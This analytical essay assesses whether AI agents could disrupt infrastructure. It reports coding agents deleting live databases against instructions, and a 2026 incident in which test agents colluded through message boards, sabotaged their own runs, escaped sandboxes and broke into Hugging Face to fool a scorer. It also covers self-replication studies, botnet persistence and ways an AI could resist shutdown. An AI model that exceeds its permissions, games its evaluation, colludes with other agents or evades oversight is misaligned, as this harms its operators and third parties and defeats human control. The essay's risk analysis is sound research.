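In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent not to make any more changes without his permission. It still wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then said the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin was able to restore it. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones.

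In December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending went down for 13 hours in part of China. According to the Financial Times, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, fix a problem, and the agent chose to delete the affected environment and rebuild it. Amazon blamed user error, because an engineer had given the agent broader permissions than intended, and said the same thing could have happened with any other tool. That explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because an experienced engineer would probably have hesitated to delete a live service in order to repair it.

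In April 2026 a small software company, PocketOS, lost its live database and recent backups in nine seconds. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had hit a login problem on a test system, found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete what it took to be test data. The deletion also erased the backups, because the hosting company stored them with the data. PocketOS's customers, car-rental firms, had to work from three-month-old records until the host recovered the rest. This is a borderline case of legitimate access, because nobody had given the agent the key for that purpose.

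None of these failures required much ability. The damage depended on what the agent had permission to destroy and how quickly backups could restore what was lost. Better agents should make fewer such mistakes, but firms will also trust them with more important systems and check them less. Nobody can yet tell which effect is larger, because companies publish only some of their failures and nobody counts the times an agent did the same job correctly.

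Each of these mistakes harmed one company or one service. To disrupt infrastructure, an agent would have to control something that many organisations share, or many agents would have to make the same mistake at once. The second is more realistic with AI than with people because copies of a model share its weaknesses, so an unusual error message that misleads one copy could mislead thousands.

### The attack on Hugging Face

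The best-documented case of agents attacking systems nobody had asked them to touch is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote an independent one, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both safety organisations, and they spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

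The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a given program to retrieve a secret piece of text, called the flag. OpenAI ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and meant to keep these agents away from the internet and from one another.

The trouble began well before July, while OpenAI was training new research models. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied software packages. Agents then used the server as a message board, and on 26 May one of them reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the next incident did not know what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats this as one of several missed warnings. On 4 July heavy use by the agents brought the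 server down. The security team rebuilt it, wiping the message board, and the tests resumed.

On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the exercises. One agent that could not solve an exercise set up a new message board, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. About 1,200 eventually took part, sending over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. They divided up the work, and some deliberately ruined their own attempts so that they could gather information for the rest.

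The agents then moved on to other companies. On 9 July one broke into a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company. It found nothing useful but kept its access as a base for later attacks. The next day another found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. On 11 July hundreds of agents began attacking Hugging Face, and about 700 eventually took part. They ran code on dozens of its servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's internal messaging system. Many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. For six more days, agents attacked OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster.

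Hugging Face was also the first to tell the public, announcing on 16 July that an autonomous system of agents had broken in, though it did not know which model the system used. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. Its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the connection on 21 July.

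The direct damage was small. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products, and Amodei calls the economic damage minimal. As far as the public record shows, the response disrupted OpenAI more than the attack disrupted anyone else, because OpenAI delayed large training runs and rebuilt much of its research security.

### Why the agents attacked

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise without solving it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. Fortune (2026) had reported in July, on less evidence, that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers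 to the exercises.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so the days they spent breaking into another company did not raise their score.

The agents persisted largely because some of the exercises were impossible. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and 93 per cent of the exercises discussed on the message board were among them. OpenAI adds that its training had sometimes rewarded earlier, smaller forms of cheating, and that the models rarely gave up. The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as outside their task, or as unethical, but joined to help their "peers". Others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Neither account reports finding any wish to do harm for its own sake.

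OpenAI had run the tests without most of the safeguards it uses for customers. When it later repeated the exercises with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls, attempts to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both results are encouraging, but they come from the company that had the failure, and it improved its monitoring knowing how this incident had happened. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the safeguards.

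Other developers have had similar incidents on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a fourth case from January 2026, which the company did not know about for more than half a year.

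### What a test range can measure

Amodei worries about a swarm more skilled than the July agents. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures such skill on test ranges, which are imitation company networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete, from first exploring the network to taking it over entirely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

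In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, but even at the lower figure, a model can now sometimes carry out a whole attack without help.

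The range is easier to attack than a defended network. AISI tells the model to attack and gives it a way into the network. Nobody watches for intruders or shuts them out, and the model isn't penalised for actions that would set off alarms. A company with a good security team might notice the same behaviour within minutes. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. The model also failed to finish a second range that includes industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack the equipment itself.

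The attack on Hugging Face fills part of this gap, because it took place on a real company's network with staff to respond. The agents got deep into the network, and the staff cut them off about two days later. But Hugging Face exists to accept and process files from strangers, which makes it easier to reach than the control room of a power company.

### The botnet warning and its critics

Amodei warns that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents about as misaligned as those of July but more capable could be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He published the essay on 12 September 2026, so this means between mid-March and mid-September 2027. He expects the possible damage to grow beyond hundreds of billions of dollars if AI gains power without adequate safeguards.

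For this to happen, a swarm of agents would have to start an attack, break into a huge variety of devices, find enough computing power to run on, survive attempts to remove it, and do serious damage with what it controlled. Amodei did not describe these steps. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) asked security specialists about the idea, and they disagreed. Most of them work for companies that sell protection against attacks.

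**Starting the attack.** Sabin points out that the July agents were in a hacking test with their safety classifiers off. Agents have less reason to attack anything in ordinary use, and OpenAI's hundredfold reduction suggests that safeguards help a great deal. But developers will keep running such tests in enormous numbers. Even if safeguards cut the rate at which agents went astray from one run in 100 to one in 10,000, a million runs would produce 100 incidents. Most would be harmless, but with a more capable swarm, a single incident might be enough to disrupt digital infrastructure.

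Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify calls a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible and very expensive, because the internet is made up of so many different networks and technologies. She also asks what "take over" would mean in practice. Hers is the strongest criticism of the warning as Amodei worded it. A method that works on one kind of device usually fails on another, and until now a person has had to adapt it.

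AI could do the adapting. Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested this for Anthropic a month after the essay, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. A small open model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) got a copy running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of copying themselves to new devices, but made mistakes when they had to do all the steps in a row. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to be able to do the same by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

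The tests left out most of what makes a real network hard to break into. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, who has studied botnets for many years at Georgia Tech and elsewhere, notes that the devices were emulated and that breaking into them was trivial. He thinks self-replicating models are coming but expects them to change who builds botnets more than what botnets can do. Chris Canal, whose company tests AI models, would have guessed that the time to worry was the summer of 2027, which falls inside Amodei's window.

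A swarm may not need to break into each network separately. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that swarms could already cause "many billions in damage" by compromising a few software suppliers whose products run everywhere. Attackers tried this route in October, when they used an AI hacking tool called ARTEX to compromise ConnectWise, whose software other companies use to manage their customers' computers. They tried to log in to more than 2,250 downstream organisations, according to an FBI notice quoted in The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026). The figure counts attempts, not successes. That attack was misuse by people, but an accidental one could spread through the same suppliers. Madduluri's point largely answers Dhamani's on damage. It does less to support a takeover of the entire internet, since even the most popular supplier's software is absent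 from most devices.

An ordinary botnet runs almost for free on the devices it has infected. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that an AI swarm also needs somewhere to run its models. If it uses a commercial model, the provider can see its activity and cut it off. If it uses an open model, someone has to pay for the computing. Lee calls this dependence "a clear leash" that defenders never had on earlier botnets.

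People can control AI agents for now, but agents that steal computing services could weaken that control. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes a criminal agent, captured in the summer, that looks for other people's poorly protected AI services and runs on them at their owners' expense. Its instructions allowed up to 100,000 malicious actions without human approval. The researchers caught it with a decoy that did not carry out its commands, so they know how it was meant to work but not how well it would have worked. The agent still depended on services that their owners could switch off.

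Zhou and Freeman's approach avoids providers by combining the computing power of infected household devices, but this makes it slow. AISI let each attempt on its 32-step range use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A cheap device handling 50 tokens a second would need more than three weeks to process that many. Breaking into a badly secured camera takes far fewer tokens than taking over a company, so a household botnet could still spread, but it would be poorly suited to difficult attacks. Zhou and Freeman warn that later systems could target the powerful processors in data centres, which would remove this limit. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that their experiments did not demonstrate this in commercial data centres.

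**Surviving removal.** A botnet that runs on its own victims has no central point that anyone can shut off. Whether it lasts then depends on how quickly it infects new devices compared with how quickly people clean old ones. Suppose the number of infected devices would double every d days if nobody cleaned any. The botnet grows only if

average time a device stays infected > d / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × d

Zhou and Freeman expect the botnet to take days to double in size. If doubling took three days without cleanup, the botnet would shrink as long as people cleaned the average device within about 4.3 days. Mirai, a botnet of cameras and routers that spread in 2016, doubled about every 75 minutes at first, so defenders would have needed to clean the average device in under two hours to shrink it.

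A slow AI botnet should be easier to contain than Mirai was, if somebody looks for it. Many television box owners would never notice the infection, and some manufacturers never issue updates. Zhou and Freeman suggest that internet providers notify infected customers and restrict them to a short list of safe websites, an approach that Engadget reports worked well against Mirai. Bailey expects that a real AI botnet would put only a small program on most devices and direct it from elsewhere in the network. Defenders could then look for the machines sending the instructions.

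A botnet can cause widespread outages without controlling the whole internet. When criminals used the Mirai botnet to attack Sony's PlayStation network, they also hit Dyn, a company that helped computers find websites, and many users in the United States and Europe could not reach Amazon, PayPal or Twitter. A future botnet could do the same with far more devices. Whether the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars would depend on how long services stayed down and what else failed.

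On this evidence, a literal takeover of the internet by September 2027 looks unlikely. A botnet that runs small AI models on insecure household devices and serious disruption through a compromised supplier are both quite plausible by then. Greg Notch of the security company Expel is too dismissive when he calls a malicious swarm "far-fetched", since 700 agents had already attacked a company together. But he is right that Amodei left out the steps between the idea and the outcome, and Zhou and Freeman's study supplies only some of them.

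### Finding and repairing flaws first

A model that can break into software can also find flaws before attackers do, so AI could leave infrastructure safer overall. In April, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, so that they could search their own software for flaws first. OpenAI has a programme for trusted defenders, Daybreak, and one for widely used open-source software, Patch the Planet.

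The number of known software flaws rose steeply in 2026. On 13 October, Microsoft fixed 1,411 flaws, compared with just over 1,100 in all of 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026) attributes the surge to the company's use of AI. Nearly 17,500 new flaws entered the main American database in October, about four times as many as a year earlier, according to International Business Times' *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026). *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the year's total passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025.

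So far attackers have used only a tiny part of this supply. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers saw attacks on just 0.23 per cent of the flaws disclosed in 2026. But the researchers counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. The rate roughly quadrupled for the flaws they consider most dangerous.

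Publishing a flaw gives users limited time to install the fix, because attackers can study the announcement and the fix to learn how to attack anyone who hasn't. The same researchers describe a flaw in remote-access software that an AI research agent found for defenders. Attackers were exploiting it within four days of the announcement.

A larger race took place in October, when AI helped two security groups find critical flaws in PHP, a language that about 70 per cent of websites reportedly use. People had suspected since 2004 that such attacks were possible, but nobody had built one that worked. Sundararajan's *Black October* recounts that technical details leaked before a repair was ready, and that volunteers did much of the repair work. According to International Business Times' *'Black October' Alert*, some government agencies took their own websites offline while they checked them,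 so they lost service without any successful attack.

Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* found that attempted attacks were widespread but confirmed break-ins were much rarer. In one confirmed campaign, attackers took full control of 24 firewalls. An attack that worked on one server rarely worked on the next, because it depended on the exact software installed there. This is good evidence for Dhamani's argument about variety. But Hacktron, which sells AI security testing, also found that the best commercial models could adapt the attack to a new target in hours, while the open models it tried could not. If open models catch up, variety will protect networks much less, and no provider will be able to cut off attackers' access to the models.

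Defenders have one lasting advantage, since a flaw they repair everywhere is gone for good. AI can also sometimes prove mathematically that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. Sundararajan reports that Anthropic checked more than 100 open-source libraries this way and found errors that had survived trillions of ordinary tests. Widely used software with active maintainers could become much safer. The household devices that Zhou and Freeman worry about have no such maintainers, so they may stay vulnerable however good AI becomes at repairing flaws.

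Repairs can also cause accidents. In November outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, and the bank JPMorgan Chase, among others. Markwayne Mullin, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, passed on a technology contact's theory that superintelligence was responsible, though he was 98 per cent certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. International Business Times' *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports more ordinary causes: a router installation at the FAA, a software bug at the bank and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, told analysts that patches and configuration changes with unintended consequences had partly caused the recent outages. If he is right, AI contributed by finding flaws faster than people could safely repair them.

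The outages are therefore not evidence for Amodei's forecast. Nor does the absence of a giant botnet so far count much against it, since the period he forecast doesn't begin until March. Zhou and Freeman's October study is more relevant because it makes one step in the forecast, the spread across unfamiliar devices, more believable. The forecast would be much more credible if a small model copied itself between ordinary devices with their usual protections in place.

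## How far an infrastructure failure spreads and what it costs

A software fault that stays inside one company does limited damage. Large losses usually come from a cascade, in which one failed system brings down others that depend on it. A cascade's reach depends mainly on how the systems are connected, and much less on whether an AI agent, a criminal or a technician started it. Past outages are therefore good evidence about the damage an AI accident could do. They are weaker evidence about the botnet Amodei warns of, because most outages stopped doing new harm once someone found the fault.

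### How one fault becomes many

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed the Windows computers that loaded it. Microsoft counted 8.5 million of them, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. NBC Chicago's *Widespread technology outage grounds flights, disrupts other services in Chicago area* reported that the crashes grounded flights at four American airlines. So few machines could cause this much disruption because airlines, banks and hospitals are typical customers for such software. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but automatic updates had already distributed it widely.

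Companies often don't know what they depend on. In June 2017 attackers hid destructive code, later named NotPetya, in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program. The American and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence. According to the best-known account, the shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in Odesa. The code spread from there through Maersk's worldwide network and wiped tens of thousands of machines.

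The Amazon Web Services failure of October 2025 began with a database service in Virginia. Two copies of an automated program that maintained the service's internet address interfered with each other and left the address blank. Amazon restored the address within about three hours, but other Amazon services that relied on the database, including the one that starts new virtual servers, took until the afternoon to recover. Customers who had never chosen to use the database also lost service.

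Recovery is slowest when the repair tools need the system that has failed. Maersk had about 150 servers that recorded who could log in to what, and each acted as a backup for the others. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the malware could reach it. After the CrowdStrike crash, staff needed recovery keys to unlock encrypted computers, and some companies had stored the keys on servers that had crashed too.

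The failure at Microsoft on 12 November 2026 spread among servers of one type, the gateways that pass users' traffic to email and other services. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams meeting service had moved to the email gateways, and North American usage was at its peak. The gateways should have handled this load, but a hidden defect made them stop responding when load was heavy.

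A simplified example shows why that was enough. Suppose 100 servers, each built to handle 100 requests at once, share 7,000 requests, or 70 each. Maintenance removes 14 servers, which raises the load to about 81 each. Extra Teams traffic then brings the total to 7,700 requests, or about 90 per server, still below the 100 each was built to handle. But if the defect freezes any server with more than 85 requests, servers start to freeze and their traffic moves to the rest. After ten have frozen, the remaining 76 have about 101 requests each, more than even a server without the defect could handle. Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026) gives a real share out of service close to the 14 per cent used here; the other numbers in the example are invented. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the real gateways were unresponsive.

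The FAA's air traffic network failed the next day. The agency's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that a technician in Arkansas had forced through a router installation without knowing that the main fibre-optic line was faulty. Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* quotes him on the "firestorm" of messages that followed over a backup copper line. The older equipment received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*.

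Safety features contributed to the failures at Amazon, Microsoft and the FAA. Amazon ran duplicate copies of its address program in case one broke. Microsoft's traffic system moved users away from failing servers, and the FAA had a second line. Such features protect well against the failure of a single part, which is what their designers had in mind, but they can also give a fault more ways to spread.

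### What contains a failure

Dividing a system into separate parts is the most dependable protection. The FAA's network stabilised after its contractor, L3Harris, blocked the Arkansas site and another in Texas. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) explains that Microsoft plans to divide its gateway capacity and make its failure zones smaller. If the 100 servers in the example formed five separate groups, a collapse in one would leave four-fifths of users unaffected. But an overloaded group could not borrow capacity from the others, so small failures would become more common.

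Spare capacity can also prevent this kind of failure. With 30 more servers, the load in the example would have peaked at 66 requests per server, and the defect would have stayed hidden. But a company has to pay for those servers every day, even though the failure may never happen.

Staged updates go to a few machines first, so that a bad one does little harm. Staging would very probably have caught CrowdStrike's file, which crashed computers at once. It did not catch the defect in a change that Microsoft released gradually from July, because the change caused no noticeable trouble for more than three months. Mint reports that the load tests missed the defect because they ran largely on older, less powerful servers.

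The FAA's routers had a similar record, with at least 68 installations before Arkansas and no known trouble at the time. Sixty-eight installations are too few to rule out a rare fault. If one installation in 1,000 went wrong, there would be a 93 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 68, yet a 3,600-installation programme would average three or four failures, and the full programme was larger than that.

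When computers fail, people can sometimes do the work by hand, as British hospitals and surgeries did on paper during the Microsoft outage. A union official quoted in Arab News' *England’s health service triggers contingency after Microsoft outage* warned of a "massive backlog" in passing on patients' details, though life-threatening call-outs appeared to be unaffected. Aviation can also stop, which a hospital or a water company can't do in the same way. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA halted departures, and all of them landed safely because some radio and radar still worked.

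### Seven failures compared

The loss estimates in the table use different methods. The White House put NotPetya's damage at $10 billion. Parametrix, a company that measures cloud risks for insurers, made the estimates for CrowdStrike and AWS. Its CrowdStrike figure covers only Fortune 500 companies and excludes Microsoft. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group put the loss from the Microsoft outage at about $7 billion, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026).

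| Event | Cause | Reach | Duration | Estimated loss | Effect on health or life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Attack through a software update | Companies in about 65 countries | Days to weeks | $10 billion | Some American hospitals lost systems; Merck's vaccine production stopped |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty automatic update | 8.5 million computers | Hours to about ten days | $5.4 billion | Signs of disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals examined |
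| AWS, October 2025 | Clash between automated programs | Thousands of websites and apps | About 15 hours | $0.5–0.65 billion in the United States | Little documented |
| Microsoft, 12 November 2026 | Defect in a July update | Problems in more than 70 countries | 24 hours; 36 to full recovery | $7 billion | Cancelled operations and disrupted cancer referrals in Britain |
| FAA, 13 November 2026 | Router installation | 17 of 22 regional centres; over 1.5 million passengers | Under 5 hours; cancellations for three days | No separate figure | No crashes |
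| United Airlines, 16 November 2026 | Unspecified system fault | Departing flights | Not published | No separate figure | None reported |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November 2026 | Software bug | Its customers and some payments at other banks | Not published | No separate figure | None reported |

Even the $7 billion figure for the Microsoft outage is uncertain, since it was a preliminary estimate that CNN first reported, according to Sky News Arabia's *7 مليارات دولار.. ثمن تعطل "مايكروسوفت*. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) puts the combined American cost of that outage and other recent ones at more than $6 billion. Divided among Microsoft 365's roughly 430 million users, $7 billion is about $16 each, less than an hour's pay for most office workers in rich countries. That seems plausible for a day without email, although Microsoft queued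 the messages and delivered them later, so people could make up some of the lost work.

NotPetya differs from the other six failures because it destroyed data. The others left most data intact, so recovery meant repairing and restarting existing systems, though even that can be slow. Microsoft had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the repair, restart it again and reconnect it, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

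### The superintelligence theory of November 2026

Several large outages in five days made many people suspect a common cause. In CNA's *Could everything be broken?*, a traveller stranded at O'Hare airport asked whether a cyberattack was responsible. Homeland Security Secretary Mullin passed on a superintelligence theory, which Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) explains. According to the theory, AI programs write and correct their own code, each correction forces further changes, much as altering one part of a house means altering others, and older systems can't keep up. Mullin gave no technical evidence for it.

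The mechanism does not fit these four cases, although an automated change can set off a cascade, as one did at AWS. A human technician installed the FAA's router. Microsoft traced its defect to its own July update and said that neither a cyberattack nor AI was involved. JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug. Only United gave no detailed cause, though it found no sign of an attack.

The details of the FAA's explanation remain disputed, though none of the competing accounts involves AI. Bedford says the cause was a bad installation on a faulty line. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new routers, believes its device worked as the installer had configured it. All of them have reason to expect lawsuits. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports that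 on 2 December the Transportation Secretary asked for an independent investigation.

An indirect link to AI is more credible for an outage that got less attention. On 17 November, a classified network at the National Security Agency went down during maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the outage on repairs to PHP flaws that AI had helped find in October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). A similar link can't be ruled out for Microsoft, which has not said what its July change was meant to fix. It can be ruled out for the FAA, because the technician was replacing old copper wire.

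### How insurers model something larger

Insurers can't estimate the cost of an unprecedented failure from past claims alone. They start with the customers who depend on a given supplier and work out what each would lose:

payment = hourly loss × (hours of outage − waiting period), up to the policy's limit

The waiting period is often 8 to 12 hours. If a firm loses $20,000 an hour and its policy has a 12-hour wait, the insurer pays nothing for a 10-hour outage and $240,000 for a 24-hour outage. This is one reason insured losses are much smaller than economic ones. Howard (2026), in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*, collected estimates of insured losses of between 1 and 10 per cent of the $7 billion.

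For larger events, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies write a scenario and run it through a model of the economy. They calculate the loss as the output expected without the event minus the output expected with it, summed over five years. This includes slow effects, such as firms putting off investment because they have lost confidence.

Their 2023 systemic-risk scenario is a cyberattack on a major payment system that disrupts business around the world. The estimated loss runs from $2.2 trillion in the mildest version to $16 trillion in the most extreme, with a weighted average of $3.5 trillion. Since the average is so near the low end, the extreme version can have a weight of at most about 9 per cent. The average assumes that the attack happens, so it is not an expected annual loss.

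In the 2015 scenario *Business Blackout*, attackers plant malicious software in power companies' control rooms and destroy 50 generators in the north-eastern United States. The blackout covers 15 states and Washington, D.C., and 93 million people lose power. Most get it back within about two weeks. In the most severe version, the attackers destroy 100 generators and recovery takes about four weeks. The economic loss is between $243 billion and just over $1 trillion, and insurers pay $21 billion to $71 billion of it.

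Both scenarios estimate financial losses carefully, but they assume that the attack succeeds. They describe a single attack followed by recovery, and neither figure allows for the possibility that a swarm of AI agents could survive in the network and attack again during the repairs. The scenarios may also underestimate people's ability to improvise. In 1970 a strike closed most of Ireland's banks for about six months, and people kept trading with cheques that nobody could cash until it ended. Shopkeepers and publicans could accept these cheques because they knew whom to trust. An online seller today would find that much harder to judge, so the Irish case makes the payment scenario less certain but does not refute it.

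### Testing "hundreds of billions of dollars"

A short calculation gives the size of outage that Amodei's figure implies:

loss = daily output × share lost × days × (1 − share made up later)

In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast world output of about $124 trillion for 2026, or $340 billion a day. Losing a tenth of that daily output for ten days would cost $340 billion. If people later made up half of the lost work, the cost would fall to $170 billion. A later forecast would change these results by only a few per cent.

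If the $7 billion figure is right, the Microsoft outage cost about 2 per cent of a day's world output. To reach $340 billion, a failure would have to cost about five times as much per day and last ten days. No outage has combined that scale with that duration, but there are partial precedents for each. A few cloud companies together serve far more customers than Microsoft 365 does, and Maersk needed about ten days to rebuild its network after NotPetya. A regional blackout could cost more than $340 billion without global reach, as it does in the most severe version of the *Business Blackout* scenario.

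"Hundreds of billions" is therefore a reasonable figure for the damage if an attack disabled several major providers or a large power grid. The claim that a swarm could do that is weaker. A loss of $340 billion would be under 0.3 per cent of a year's world output. By comparison, output in 2020, during the pandemic, fell about 6 per cent short of earlier expectations.

### When money is a poor measure

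Spending on electricity is only a few per cent of most economies, but almost everything else depends on it. Hulten's theorem, which values a small improvement by its share of spending, is badly wrong about a large loss. The weak-link formula for an economy gives a better idea. Suppose electricity is 2 per cent of spending and x is the share of the usual supply that remains. With the same elasticity of 0.5, output falls to

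Y = 1 / (0.98 + 0.02/x)

| Electricity remaining | Fall in output by share of spending | Fall in output by the weak-link formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 15% |
| 1% | 2% | 66% |

Even the figures in the last column are probably too low for the first days of a blackout, before people have had time to find substitutes. They also leave out deaths, since measured output hardly changes if a blackout kills, for example, a retired woman who depends on an oxygen machine.

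Evidence on deaths comes mostly from power cuts. In August 2003 a blackout across the north-eastern United States and Canada left New York without electricity for up to about two days. In *Lights Out* (2012), Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell found that deaths in the city rose by 28 per cent, or about 90. Officials had attributed only six deaths to the blackout. Most of the others looked like ordinary deaths from disease and could be linked to the blackout only through statistics.

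Between Hurricane Maria's landfall in Puerto Rico in 2017 and the end of that year, the average household went an estimated 84 days without electricity and 68 without water, according to a household survey by Nishant Kishore and colleagues, *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (2018). They estimated 4,645 additional deaths, with a plausible range from 793 to 8,498, and linked about a third of the deaths after the storm to delayed or interrupted medical care. Researchers at George Washington University used death records to estimate 2,975 additional deaths over about five months. The government's first count was 64. Nobody can fully separate the effect of the blackout from that of the storm.

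A rough extrapolation shows how much duration matters. If the 93 million people who lose power in *Business Blackout* died at New York's 2003 rate, a two-day blackout would kill about 1,000 of them. At Puerto Rico's rate, using the lower estimate, months of disruption would kill about 84,000. The second figure is too high for a four-week blackout without a hurricane, but a January blackout could kill more people in its first days than New York's did in August.

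Failures that affect only computers have killed far fewer people, as far as anyone can tell. *Hacked to Death?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) compared American hospitals before and during ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment. Among Medicare patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to 4 in 100, which implied 42 to 67 additional deaths between 2016 and 2021. Other hospitals could usually take patients during these attacks, which would not be possible if every hospital in a country lost its systems.

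### Where disruption becomes catastrophe

Official and academic thresholds for catastrophe differ greatly. The British government's National Risk Register calls its top band "catastrophic", and that band begins at about 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, writing about the whole world in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), thought that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would clearly count as a global catastrophe and that 10,000 deaths or $10 billion would not. Amodei's hundreds of billions would be a catastrophe on the British scale but would fall between Bostrom and Ćirković's two figures. Only the upper end of the payment scenario would clearly count as a global catastrophe by their standard.

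For essential services, duration is a more useful guide to severity than cost, because backups run out. Many mobile phone masts have batteries for a few hours. Hospital generators usually have fuel for a few days, and fuel deliveries depend on pumps, roads and payments. Water companies can use stored water for a while, but then need power for pumping and treatment. A reasonable working threshold for a national catastrophe is therefore the loss of power or water to tens of millions of people for more than about a week. A month without office email would be extremely expensive but would not meet that threshold if hospitals and utilities kept working.

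The threshold could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. In a hard frost, people could start dying in large numbers after two days, while a region with good deliveries of fuel and water might manage for three weeks. The threshold also depends on how many places fail together. The mainland sent Puerto Rico crews, generators and medicine, though slowly and never enough, but a country whose neighbours had all lost power in the same week would have nobody to send such help.

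## From disruption to loss of control or extinction

The seven failures compared earlier all ended because people could reach the broken equipment, repair or replace it, and rely on the repair to last. A failure becomes permanent only if something keeps undoing the repairs or nobody is left to make them.

Unlike a faulty router, a hostile AI system might try to stop people from fixing it. Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy that people could always shut down a superintelligence, because it could copy itself across the internet, persuade staff to leave it running, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. They also cite researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its source code to a government with little to lose and promise help with world domination. All of this is conjecture. In the nearest real case, the attack on Hugging Face, staff shut the agents out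 within days.

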